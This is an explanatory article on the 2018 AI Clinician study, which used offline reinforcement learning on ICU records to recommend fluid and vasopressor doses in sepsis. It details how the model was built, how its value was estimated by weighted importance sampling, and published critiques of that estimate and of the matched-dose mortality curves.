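# Aldo Faisal and the 2018 AI Clinician paper on reinforcement learning for sepsis

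## What is the AI Clinician, and how did it learn from hospital records?

The AI Clinician is a computer program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Vasopressors are drugs, such as norepinephrine, that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the program in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018). They built it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a sequence of decisions that maximises a reward. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, which nobody would permit on critically ill patients, so this one learned only from records of doctors' treatment decisions and which patients survived. This approach is called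 offline reinforcement learning. They reported that the learned rule had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own practice, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses it would have recommended.

Anthony Gordon and Aldo Faisal, of Imperial College London, are the joint corresponding authors. Gordon belongs to Imperial's Department of Surgery and Cancer, and Faisal to its departments of bioengineering and computing. They conceived the study with Matthieu Komorowski, and Komorowski and Faisal then designed and ran the experiments and analysed the data. Faisal had already published a reinforcement learning method for controlling the infusion of propofol, an anaesthetic, with a co-author named Lowery in 2013. Komorowski did the project as doctoral work, which ended in his 2019 thesis, *Machine learning approaches to optimise the management of patients with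 sepsis*. The other two authors were Leo Celi, from the Harvard–MIT laboratory that provided the training records, and Omar Badawi, who worked for Philips Healthcare, whose database was used for the test.

### The clinical problem

In sepsis, blood vessels relax, blood pressure falls and organs get too little blood. Doctors can give fluid to fill the circulation, a vasopressor to tighten the vessels, or both. But excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can cut off the blood supply to tissue. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional sequence as aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and starting vasopressors if the shock persists.

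The evidence for that sequence is thin. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international guidelines, still suggests giving fluid before vasopressors, but rates the certainty of the evidence for this order as very low. If a patient's organs are still short of blood after the first 30 mL per kilogram, its panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. Large trials have not shown either approach to be better. The American trial *Early restrictive or liberal fluid management* (2023) found no significant difference in mortality between them. In *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,000 emergency patients to early vasopressors with little fluid, or to more fluid with later vasopressors. The first group received about 1.1 litres less fluid over 24 hours. Both groups had a median of 76 days alive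 and out of hospital by day 90, but fluid on the lungs was more common in the group given more fluid (5.0 per cent against 0.6).

Practice therefore varies a good deal from one doctor to the next. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Faisal, wrote in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that the problem has no clear optimal solution, "at least to the human eye". The AI Clinician rests on the possibility that a computer could find one. Trials compare average results, and two strategies can have the same average result even if each suits some patients and harms others. If doctors have treated similar patients differently, their records resemble a large accidental experiment, and a program might use them to work out which dose suited which patients. The weakness of this approach is that doctors do not choose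 doses at random.

### The records

The training data came from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care records from one Boston teaching hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. After exclusions, 17,083 admissions remained. The team used a random 80 per cent of them (13,666) to build models and the other 3,417 to choose one. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), which Philips holds and which gathers records from hospitals across the United States. Wighton wrote in Imperial's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system had learned from the records of about 100,000 patients. That figure combines the two databases, but the treatment rule came only from the 13,666 admissions used to build the models.

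The eRI is easy to confuse with the eICU Collaborative Research Database, a free public sample of some 200,000 stays taken from it. The full eRI is not publicly available, according to *The AI Clinician*, the Imperial College London web page that releases the code. Outsiders can rebuild the model from MIMIC-III, but they cannot rerun the main test unless Philips gives them access to the eRI.

Much of the eRI was unusable. It holds more than 3.3 million admissions to 459 intensive care units, but the records vary in completeness by unit and year. Because the model works in four-hour steps, the team wanted at least six fluid records and six vasopressor records a day, and excluded a hospital's data for any year that averaged fewer. This removed 331 of the 459 units. In a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*,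 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained that many hospitals had never stored infusion pump rates, and that norepinephrine prescriptions appeared under more than 10,000 different free-text labels. They thought the exclusions were unlikely to cause much bias, because a hospital's shortage of IT staff should have little effect on how its patients respond to fluid. That is plausible, but the model was still tested only on the minority of units with good records.

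Patients in both databases were adults who met the current international definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and at least 2 points on SOFA, a score of organ failure. The team excluded patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, because decisions at that stage no longer aim at survival and would have been misleading training examples. Patients were assumed to be in this group if they had received vasopressors, were off them when the data window closed, and died within 24 hours.

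In MIMIC-III, the outcome was death within 90 days (18.9 per cent of admissions). The eRI has no 90-day follow-up, so the team counted deaths in hospital instead (16.4 per cent). A patient who went home and died on day 60 would therefore count as a death in MIMIC-III but as a survivor in the eRI. As a check, the team also trained the model on hospital deaths in MIMIC-III and reported that it still performed well.

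### From measurements to a policy

Komorowski and colleagues modelled sepsis as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The "AI policy" is the one the program learned, and the "clinicians' policy" is what doctors did.

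To define the states, the team took 48 variables per patient, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and treatments received, over roughly three days around the onset of sepsis. They divided each record into four-hour steps and averaged or summed the values within each step. They replaced missing values by carrying the last one forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps in MIMIC-III from similar records. They then used k-means clustering, which sorts data points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. They chose 750 groups, and each became a state. With more than 1,000, many states would have held very few observations. They also added two end states, for survival and death. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), a replication from the released code, gives a maximum of 20 steps per patient.

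Each action combines a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose. For each treatment, level 1 means no dose, and the other four levels are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. With five levels for each treatment, there are 25 possible actions.

| Level | Fluid (mL in 4 hours) | Vasopressor (highest rate in the 4 hours, µg/kg/min, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
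| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | above 530 | above 0.45 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) had already combined MIMIC-III, 48 features, four-hour windows and a five-by-five grid, though it used the features directly as the state and gave rewards during treatment when clinical measures improved.

Dividing fluid doses into quartiles makes the middle levels tiny, because most four-hour windows contain little more than a background drip. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the program on a newer version of the Boston database and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians. Level 3 for fluid came to 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician likened to "sprinkling water on her". The top level covers too wide a range. A dose of 600 mL counts as the same action as the guideline's 30 mL per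 kilogram, which is 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient.

The transition probabilities come from simple counts. If doctors took a given action in a given state 100 times, and 30 of those patients were in state 538 at the next step, the probability is 0.3. The team removed transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the program to choices that doctors made fairly often. At about 14 steps per patient, the training set has roughly 200,000 steps for 18,750 combinations of state and action. That is an average of only about ten each, and doctors' habits make the spread very uneven. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that more than 5 per cent of doctors had taken the advised action in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves nearly a third of states where the advised action was rarer.

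The same reply includes a check on the counts. The model generated 2.5 million imaginary patient histories under the clinicians' policy, and 22.47 per cent of them ended in death, against 22.5 per cent in the data. The reply does not explain why the second figure is higher than the 18.9 per cent in the original article. The match means that the model reproduces the overall results of ordinary care, on which its counts were built. The match is much weaker evidence about what would happen under different doses.

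The reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with no intermediate rewards. A program rewarded for better blood pressure might learn to improve blood pressure at the expense of survival, and the paper cites trials in which treatments that improved such short-term measures worsened long-term survival. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, is 0.99, so a reward 17 steps away, or nearly three days, still counts for 84 per cent of its full value.

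With these pieces in place, the value of a policy in any state follows from the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s',s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total discounted reward for a patient in state $s$ under policy $\pi$. $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in that state, and $T(s',s,a)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching $s'$, which is zero except when $s'$ is survival or death. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less.

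Policy iteration uses the equation to find the best policy. The program starts with a random policy and computes the value of every state under it. It then assigns each state the permitted action with the highest expected value, recomputes the values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The result is a lookup table with one advised action for each of the 750 states. The team built 500 models, each from a different random selection of the training data, and kept one.

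### One patient, two steps

Suppose the patient is a 68-year-old woman with pneumonia who weighs 70 kg. In the first four-hour step, her mean arterial pressure averages 61 mmHg and her lactate, a sign that tissue is short of oxygen, is 3.4 mmol/L. The program puts her 48 values on a common scale and finds the nearest cluster centre, say state 212.

Suppose doctors in the training data mostly gave one of two treatments to patients in state 212. Some gave level 4 fluid and no vasopressor, after which 30 per cent of their patients were in state 538, with a value of 60, and 70 per cent were in state 77, with a value of 20. (Ignoring discounting, a value of 60 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of survival, and 20 to a 60 per cent chance.) Others gave level 2 of both, after which 60 per cent of their patients were in state 538 and 40 per cent in state 77. The first treatment has a value of 0.99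 × (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20), or 31.7, and the second has a value of 0.99 × (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20), or 43.6. The program recommends the second and converts it into doses by taking the median of each level, which might be 30 mL of fluid over the four hours and norepinephrine at 0.04 µg/kg/min.

Her doctor agrees. In the next step her pressure averages 68 and her lactate is 2.5, which puts her closest to the centre of state 538. The table's entry for that state might be level 3 fluid and no vasopressor, so the advice would be to give about 100 mL of fluid and stop the norepinephrine. Neither the reward nor the lookup table discourages such an abrupt change. How she reached state 538 affects the advice only as far as the 48 variables record it.

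### What the design leaves out

The AI Clinician recommends only fluids and vasopressors. It does not cover antibiotics, surgery to remove the source of an infection or support for failing organs. The authors wrote that including every intervention would have required a much larger dataset. If two patients in the same state receive the same fluid and vasopressor, but one gets the right antibiotic six hours sooner, the model treats the difference in their outcomes as chance.

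The model also misses changes within each four-hour step. Because it keeps only the highest vasopressor rate in each step, ten minutes at a high dose and four hours at that dose count as the same action. Doctors work faster than this. In the trial by Peake and colleagues, staff reassessed patients every hour for the first six hours. Komorowski and colleagues conceded in 2019 that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it a trade-off with the availability of data. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) applied the same selection rules to MIMIC-III with one-hour steps, so the database allows shorter steps, though with more gaps to fill.

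Doctors also saw things that the database did not record. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said they would want more information from the bedside before deciding, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, and some mentioned how ill the patient looked. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests using tests like the leg raise to guide fluid treatment, rather than physical examination or static measurements alone. If doctors gave more fluid to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody recorded, the counts would make fluid look harmful. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the data represent a patient's true condition only partially. They did check one consequence of the Markov assumption, that the chance of leaving a state should not depend on how long the patient has been in it, and found a good fit in virtually all states.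 However, a model can pass that check even if it lacks the variable that determined the doctor's choice.

### What the policy advised

For the eRI patients, the AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than doctors had given. When a doctor's vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower three times out of four. When the amount of fluid differed, doctors had given more than recommended about as often as they had given less.

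Doctors in the eRI had their patients on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the AI policy would have raised that to 30 per cent, mostly by giving small doses to more people. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues noted that the program recommended less than 0.22 µg/kg/min for most patients it advised putting on a vasopressor, and that its advice covered sepsis of any severity, including patients who were not in shock. The advice goes further than the trial by Peake and colleagues, which tried less fluid and earlier vasopressors as a general rule for patients already in shock and found no gain in days alive and out of hospital.

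## How did the authors estimate that the AI's policy beat the doctors', and can the estimate be trusted?

No doctor had ever treated patients by the AI's policy, so there were no patient outcomes from which to judge it directly. A trial would have produced them, but nobody would run one without evidence that the policy's advice was reasonably safe. The team therefore had to estimate the policy's value from the records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way, which is called off-policy evaluation.

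The quickest estimate would come from the Markov decision process, which already gives every state a value under the AI policy. But the AI policy is chosen to have the highest value in that model, so the model tends to overestimate how good it is. If six patients in one state received an unusual dose and all six survived by chance, the model would rate that dose as excellent. The replication in *Trajectory Inspection* found a state where the policy's advice was based on about as few cases. Patients in that state had mostly normal readings, and doctors most often gave about 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 mL plus a vasopressor, which doctors had given 6 times out of 632.

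Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, measured the effect of such rare actions with a simulator built from MIMIC-III by nearly the same method. When they set the minimum number of observations at five, as in the original, the best policy in the simulator saved 96 per cent of patients, compared with 77 per cent who survived in the data. They called the 96 per cent figure unreasonably high and suspected that the policy was exploiting rare actions that had turned out well by chance. Raising the minimum to 20 lowered survival to 88 per cent.

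### Weighted importance sampling

Komorowski's team used the outcomes of real patients instead. Some patients happened to receive, step after step, what the AI policy would have advised, and their outcomes are evidence of how the policy would do. Weighted importance sampling gives these patients large weights and everyone else small ones. The weight of a patient whose record has $H$ steps is

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{1}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{0}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

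Here $a_t$ is the action the doctors took at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the patient's state at that step. The top of the fraction is the probability that the AI policy takes this action in this state, and the bottom is the probability that doctors take it. Dividing by the doctors' probability corrects for how often they made each choice. If they gave a dose to one in ten patients in some state, each patient who got it counts as ten.

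The policy's estimated value is then a weighted average of the patients' discounted rewards, which start from +100 for a survivor and −100 for a death. (The team's version divides each weight by the average weight at the same step, which comes to the same thing when all records are equally long.)

The unmodified AI policy always takes its advised action, so a patient whose doctor departed from that advice even once would get a weight of zero. This would exclude nearly all patients from the estimate, so the team softened the policy for the evaluation. The softened version takes the advised action 99 per cent of the time and divides the other 1 per cent among the remaining 24 actions, about 0.04 per cent each.

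Suppose a patient's record has three steps, and doctors chose each of the recorded actions 30 per cent of the time. If all three actions match the AI's advice, the patient's weight is (0.99/0.3)³, or about 36. If one differs, the weight falls to 0.015, so it would take about 2,400 such patients to count as much as one patient whose actions all matched.

### The reported values

The team scored all 500 candidate models on MIMIC-III admissions they had held back. They estimated how much each score might vary by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the patients at random many times and recalculating. They then kept the model with the highest 95 per cent lower bound, a cautious estimate that the true value should exceed. The best of 500 noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the test on the eRI, which was not used to choose the model, matters more. In that test, the median value was 84.5 for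 the AI policy (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7) and 56.9 for the clinicians' policy (54.7 to 58.8).

The team also checked whether the program had benefited from receiving laboratory results too early, since the databases timestamp each result to when the blood was drawn and doctors see it later. Delaying the results of slow tests by four hours barely changed the estimate, which came to 85.1.

Another check was less reassuring. The true probability that doctors would take a given action is unknown, so the team estimated it from how often doctors had taken that action in each state. Because the states depend on the clustering, the team held the AI policy fixed and produced 500 versions of the clinicians' policy from 500 clusterings. The AI policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound only 66.4 per cent of the time. In the rest, the data did not separate the two policies at that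 level of confidence. The team correctly pointed out that their selection method discards models that score badly for this reason, but a version of the doctors' behaviour is not more likely to be correct because it makes the AI policy look good.

The estimate is this sensitive because errors in the weights multiply from step to step. If doctors take an action 30 per cent of the time but the model estimates 24 per cent, each such step inflates the weight by a quarter, and after 14 steps it is about 23 times too large. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and Faisal, studied this problem in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018). In a toy navigation task, an average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could shift a policy's estimated value by more than 50 per cent. In sepsis records, their estimates of doctors' choices were less accurate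 for sicker patients. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), their best method's error was 0.13 for the mildest cases and 0.20 for the most severe. They did not test the AI Clinician's own method of counting within clusters, so its error is unknown.

### What the values mean in deaths

The 2018 article gives values on a scale from −100 to 100 and does not convert them into deaths. A rough conversion comes from Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Faisal, Komorowski and Celi are co-authors of that work too, and it came out in May 2018, while *Nature Medicine* was still reviewing the AI Clinician. If a fraction $m$ of patients die and the average record has $T$ steps, then

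$$V\approx\gamma^{T}\times100\times(1-2m)$$

For the researchers' own data, the formula gives the doctors a value of 30, using a discount factor of 0.95, 13 steps and 21 per cent mortality. This agrees with the researchers' estimate.

The AI Clinician's discount factor is 0.99. The article does not give the average length of an eRI record, but Komorowski and colleagues reported an average of 14.4 steps for MIMIC-III in their 2019 reply. If eRI records are the same length, the clinicians' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent of eRI patients who died. The AI policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to about 1 per cent.

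| Assumed record length | Clinicians' policy (56.9) | AI policy (84.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 steps (a full 72 hours) | 15.9% die | below zero |
| 14.4 steps | 17.1% die | 1.2% die |
| 10 steps | 18.5% die | 3.3% die |
| no discounting | 21.6% die | 7.8% die |

This calculation is rough because it treats all records as equally long, and survivors' records may differ in length from non-survivors'. But even with no discounting, the AI policy's mortality would be less than half the real figure, and under the assumptions that fit the doctors best, it would be near zero.

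A mortality of 1 per cent would mean that different doses of fluid and vasopressor could have saved about 12,000 of the 13,000 eRI patients who died. The team never claimed this, but wrote that even a small percentage reduction in mortality would save tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide. They also wrote that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that lower sepsis mortality had failed.

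Neither treatment could have prevented some of these deaths. In *Trajectory Inspection*, the researchers picked a starting state from which every simulated patient survived under the learned policy. One of the real patients who had started there had stage IIIA lung cancer and died of respiratory failure.

The effects of doses also seem hard to detect in the records. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on data from 33,779 patients to predict changes in severity scores 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Adding the doses the patients would receive hardly improved the predictions, and shuffling those doses hardly worsened them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have failed to use the dose information, and severity at 18 hours is not the same as survival. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better doses would prevent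 nearly every death.

### Who counts in the estimate

The likeliest source of the implausible figure is the weighting. If a few patients carry most of the weight, the estimate describes them and says little about anyone else. The effective sample size measures how many patients in practice determine a weighted average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of 100 three-step patients from the earlier example matches the advice throughout and the other 99 each differ from it once, the effective sample size is 1.1. The estimate is then roughly the outcome of one patient.

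Gottesman and colleagues examined this using data very like the AI Clinician's, with 19,275 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, four-hour steps, the same 25 actions and 750 clusters. They learned a policy on 80 per cent of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of these had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, at 3.7 steps (about 15 hours) against an average of 13, because a shorter stay gives the doctors' actions fewer chances to differ from the policy's. Even for a policy of always taking the doctors' most common action, the estimate used only 167 patients.

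Gottesman and colleagues did not soften the policy in their test, so every mismatch removed a patient completely. Softening keeps all 79,073 eRI patients in the calculation, but each mismatch cuts a patient's weight roughly 2,400-fold, so many contribute almost nothing. The 2018 article does not report an effective sample size. If the share were the same as in the Gottesman test, about 500 eRI patients would determine the result. That number would be reasonable, but the patients would not be typical of the rest because the method selects for short, uneventful stays.

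The problem persists, and it also affects research on other conditions. Fewer patients are available to test a policy as it moves further from what doctors do. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients for one learned policy. That is 0.21 per cent, and a common rule of thumb is at least 10 per cent. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) give the AI Clinician as an example of a policy that maximises estimated value, and warn that such maximisation is "drawn toward precisely the treatments the records cannot verify".

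The AI's policy may also depend on how the patient data are grouped into clusters. Gottesman and colleagues learned a policy from 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14 per cent. They did not test 750 clusters, the number the AI Clinician used, so the figures do not apply directly to it. But its team also began with 500 clusterings and kept one. If the 500 resulting models disagreed to a similar degree, the advice for a given patient would depend heavily on which model happened to score best.

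### Policies that should have scored badly

Gottesman and colleagues tested evaluation methods on an obviously bad policy of never giving any fluid or vasopressor. One form of weighted importance sampling scored this policy above the doctors, a random policy and the learned policy. Only patients who received no treatment match the never-treat policy at every step, and they were less ill to begin with. A second estimator, which also uses a model's predictions, favoured the learned policy, but the model's overestimates carried over into it. In the same data, a value of about 50 already meant that nobody died, yet the model's predictions alone gave the learned policy a value of 70.

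They also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment is associated with death in the records. The records include almost no very ill patients who went untreated, so they can't show that withholding treatment is worse.

Weighted importance sampling can miss this mistake. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are stable, of whom 5 die, and 20 are critical, of whom 12 die. A new policy agrees with the doctors about the stable patients but advises no treatment for the critical ones. The doctors treated all 20 critical patients, so those patients get almost no weight. The estimate depends almost entirely on the stable 80, and mortality appears to fall from 17 per cent to about 6. With unlimited data, a few untreated critical patients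 would turn up and their enormous weights would correct the error, but in practice there are hardly any. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues gave this as a reason for leaving such estimates out of their own sepsis paper, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021).

The AI Clinician's minimum of five observations stops the program from recommending treatments that nobody tried, but the program can still favour uncommon ones.

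### The zero-drug dispute

The AI Clinician team also scored a "zero-drug" policy of never giving either treatment, and it beat the clinicians' policy in most of the 500 models. Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed this out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), writing that the result "does not pass the smell test". They argued that importance sampling counts the hardest cases against the doctors but largely ignores them when scoring the AI policy, which could "game the system" by recommending different treatment from the doctors' for patients likely to die. They also attempted a replication, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. The replication differs too much from the original study to show how the AI Clinician behaves, but the zero-drug objection is based on a chart in the original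 article.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug score is not comparable with the others. They said weighted importance sampling discards patients who received a drug, so the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest. They denied that this affected the AI policy. If it did, they argued, the program would mostly advise giving nothing, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. The clinicians' policy is closer to zero-drug than the AI policy, yet it scored lowest of the three. They cited the 513 states where more than 5 per cent of doctors had done what the program advised as evidence that it avoids treatments doctors almost never use.

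The reply shows that the AI policy is not a disguised version of never treating, but it does not settle the objection about which patients count when the policy is scored. Even the AI policy would have kept eRI patients off vasopressors 70 per cent of the time. The treatment of a stable patient who needed no vasopressor and received none can match that advice for days. Treatment for a patient in shock will seldom match for long, because doctors keep adjusting the dose across several levels. Stable patients could therefore dominate the AI policy's score even if its advice for unstable ones is aggressive. The reply's concession about the zero-drug policy also applies, in a milder form, to any policy that departs from what doctors did.

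The figure of 513 states does not solve this problem either, because it describes single decisions, while the weights depend on whole sequences of them. If doctors take the advised action 5 per cent of the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 8,000 will receive the advised action at three steps in a row.

Komorowski and colleagues did not report the effective sample size in the eRI or how ill the most heavily weighted patients were, though both figures would do much to settle the matter. They wrote only that there was "no indication" that the AI policy favours the least sick. In their reply they acknowledge that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem", repeat the original article's caution that the confidence intervals may be biased, and present the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is nowhere near ready for patients. The 2018 abstract made a stronger claim,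 that the value of the program's treatment was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. The estimate for the AI policy is too fragile to support the word "reliably", although the estimate for the doctors is sound, because every patient counts towards it and it agrees with the real death rate.

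## Does lower mortality where doctors matched the AI show that its advice was right?

The 2018 article's other main argument does not use weighting. Komorowski and colleagues compared the doses that eRI patients received with the doses the AI policy would have advised, and looked at which patients died. Vasopressor doses were close to the advised ones 58 per cent of the time, to within 0.02 µg/kg/min or 10 per cent, whichever was smaller. Fluid doses were close about 36 per cent of the time, to within 10 mL an hour or 10 per cent. According to the abstract, mortality was lowest in patients whose actual doses matched the AI's decisions.

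The evidence is two curves, one for each treatment. At every four-hour step, the team calculated the dose gap, which is the dose a patient received minus the dose the AI policy would have advised. They then averaged each patient's gaps and plotted mortality against the average. According to the article, mortality was lowest when the average gap was near zero and rose as patients received increasingly more or less than advised, which gives a U shape. Among patients who received less vasopressor than advised, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min.

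If the advice were right, one would expect a U-shaped curve, because both too little and too much treatment would do harm. But the same shape can appear when the dose makes no difference to any patient.

### Why the sickest patients end up on both sides

The problem is confounding, in which something that affects both treatment and outcome creates a false or distorted link between them. Here that is probably how ill the patient was. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who die more often whatever the treatment. Patients who received far more than the AI advised will therefore include many of the most ill, which is enough to raise mortality on the right side of the U-shaped curve. Jeter and colleagues gave the example of a patient who receives 800 mL more fluid than advised in four hours and may already have been sicker. They added that the curves do not account for whether patients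 got their antibiotics in time.

Severity can also raise mortality on the left arm, where patients received less than the AI recommended. A dose can fall far below the recommendation only if the recommended dose was large. The AI policy learned from records in which large doses went mostly to very ill patients, so it may also recommend large doses mostly for them. If it does, the patients with large shortfalls are mostly those whose readings were alarming, and such patients often die.

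An invented example shows the two effects together. Suppose that doses have no effect on survival and that 800 of 1,000 patients are mild cases, of whom 5 per cent die. Doctors give them no vasopressor, and the program advises none. The other 200 are severe cases, of whom 40 per cent die. For each severe case, the doctor tosses a coin to choose between 0.1 and 0.5 µg/kg/min, and a separate coin toss decides which of the two doses the program advises.

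| Dose gap (µg/kg/min) | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (less than advised) | 50 severe | 20 | 40% |
| 0 (matched) | 800 mild, 100 severe | 80 | 9% |
| +0.4 (more than advised) | 50 severe | 20 | 40% |

Mortality is more than four times as high when doses are above or below the AI's advice as when they match it, even though the advice for severe cases was random and no dose helped or harmed anyone.

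The real data also had a large group of patients for whom doctors and the AI policy agreed to give no vasopressor. Doctors had eRI patients on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the AI policy would have done so 30 per cent of the time. Even with no overlap, those times add up to 47 per cent, so both gave none at least 53 per cent of the time. Agreement to give no vasopressor therefore made up at least 53 of the 58 percentage points of agreement. The team did not report this figure. It is calculated from the published percentages and assumes that they all cover the same time steps.

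By the same arithmetic, doctors and the AI policy can both have chosen a vasopressor no more than about 5 per cent of the time. If both had chosen one 10 per cent of the time, both would have chosen none 63 per cent of the time, which is more than their total agreement of 58 per cent. Doctors gave a vasopressor 17 per cent of the time, so for at least 12 of those 17 percentage points the policy would have given none. These limits could be a few points out because the published figures are not fully consistent. The article's numbers imply that doctors gave less than advised about 31.5 per cent of the time, yet the policy advised a vasopressor only 30 per cent of the time. Still, the 58 per cent agreement is very weak evidence that the program chose good doses for patients in shock.

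Comparing patients of similar severity would remove part of the problem, but the published curves plot raw mortality. Even careful adjustment could use only what the database recorded. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that reinforcement learning from such records assumes no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". They give a doctor's overall impression of the patient as an example of what is missing. They nevertheless repeat the matched-dose result without mentioning that severity alone could produce it.

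### The same curve from bad advice

Gottesman and colleagues also tested this kind of curve by plotting mortality against the dose gap for three policies. The policy they had learned from MIMIC-III produced the familiar U with its lowest point at zero. The curves looked much the same for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the researchers could not tell the three policies apart.

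Under the never-treat policy, the advised dose is always zero, so the gap equals the dose the patient received. The curve therefore shows only that patients on higher doses die more often.

The other two policies gave similar curves partly because the researchers grouped doses into quartiles, as the AI Clinician team did. Most doses in the records are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in each of the lower three quartiles is close to zero on a chart that includes the largest doses. Recommending any of these three levels hardly differs from recommending no drug, so the gap between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received is again roughly the dose received.

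This applies well to the AI Clinician's fluid curve, where the chart extends to 1,200 mL on either side and levels 2 and 3 stop at 180 mL. It applies less well to vasopressors, because the chart extends to 1 µg/kg/min and level 4 covers 0.22 to 0.45, a range too wide to ignore. But most of the vasopressor doses the AI policy advised were below 0.22.

Gottesman and colleagues recommended avoiding such measures and asking clinical experts whether a policy makes sense. They noted that wider, equal-sized dose levels would reduce the grouping problem but leave very few observations of the most severely ill patients.

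Their test shows that a U-shaped curve is not evidence that a policy's advice is better than random. It does not show that the AI Clinician's advice was as poor as random advice, because they tested their own learned policy. The AI Clinician team could have run the same comparison in the eRI. They had already built random and zero-drug policies to compare estimated values, but the dose-gap curves in the article cover only the AI policy.

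### Doses that cancel out

Komorowski and colleagues pointed out another weakness of the curves in their 2019 reply to Jeter's group. Because the gap is an average over each patient's whole record, a patient who received a litre more than advised and later a litre less counts as having matched the policy perfectly. Averaging also hides large single differences. If a patient with 18 steps receives 900 mL less than advised in one of them and the exact dose in the others, the average gap is only 50 mL. So doctors did not follow the advice for every patient at the bottom of the U, although the abstract suggests they did.

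The reply included a new figure that added up the size of each patient's gaps regardless of direction, so that a litre over and a litre under made two litres of disagreement instead of cancelling out. The figure was meant to show how mortality varied with this total. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that this gave "a different picture", but did not say what they concluded from it.

The new measure solves the cancelling problem but makes confounding worse. A stable patient who needs no vasopressor and gets none adds nothing to the total, however long the stay, while a patient in shock on a high, frequently changing dose adds to it at almost every step. If the dose differs from the advice by 0.1 µg/kg/min at each of 18 steps, the total reaches 1.8. A high total can therefore mean that doctors ignored good advice, or only that the patient was very ill for a long time.

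### Other objections and the replies

Jeter and colleagues also described one patient in their replication whose mean arterial pressure was often below the usual target of 65 mmHg between about hours 20 and 35. Their program advised no treatment during that time. They attributed this to the reward, which was based only on survival and so did not teach the program how doses affect blood pressure.

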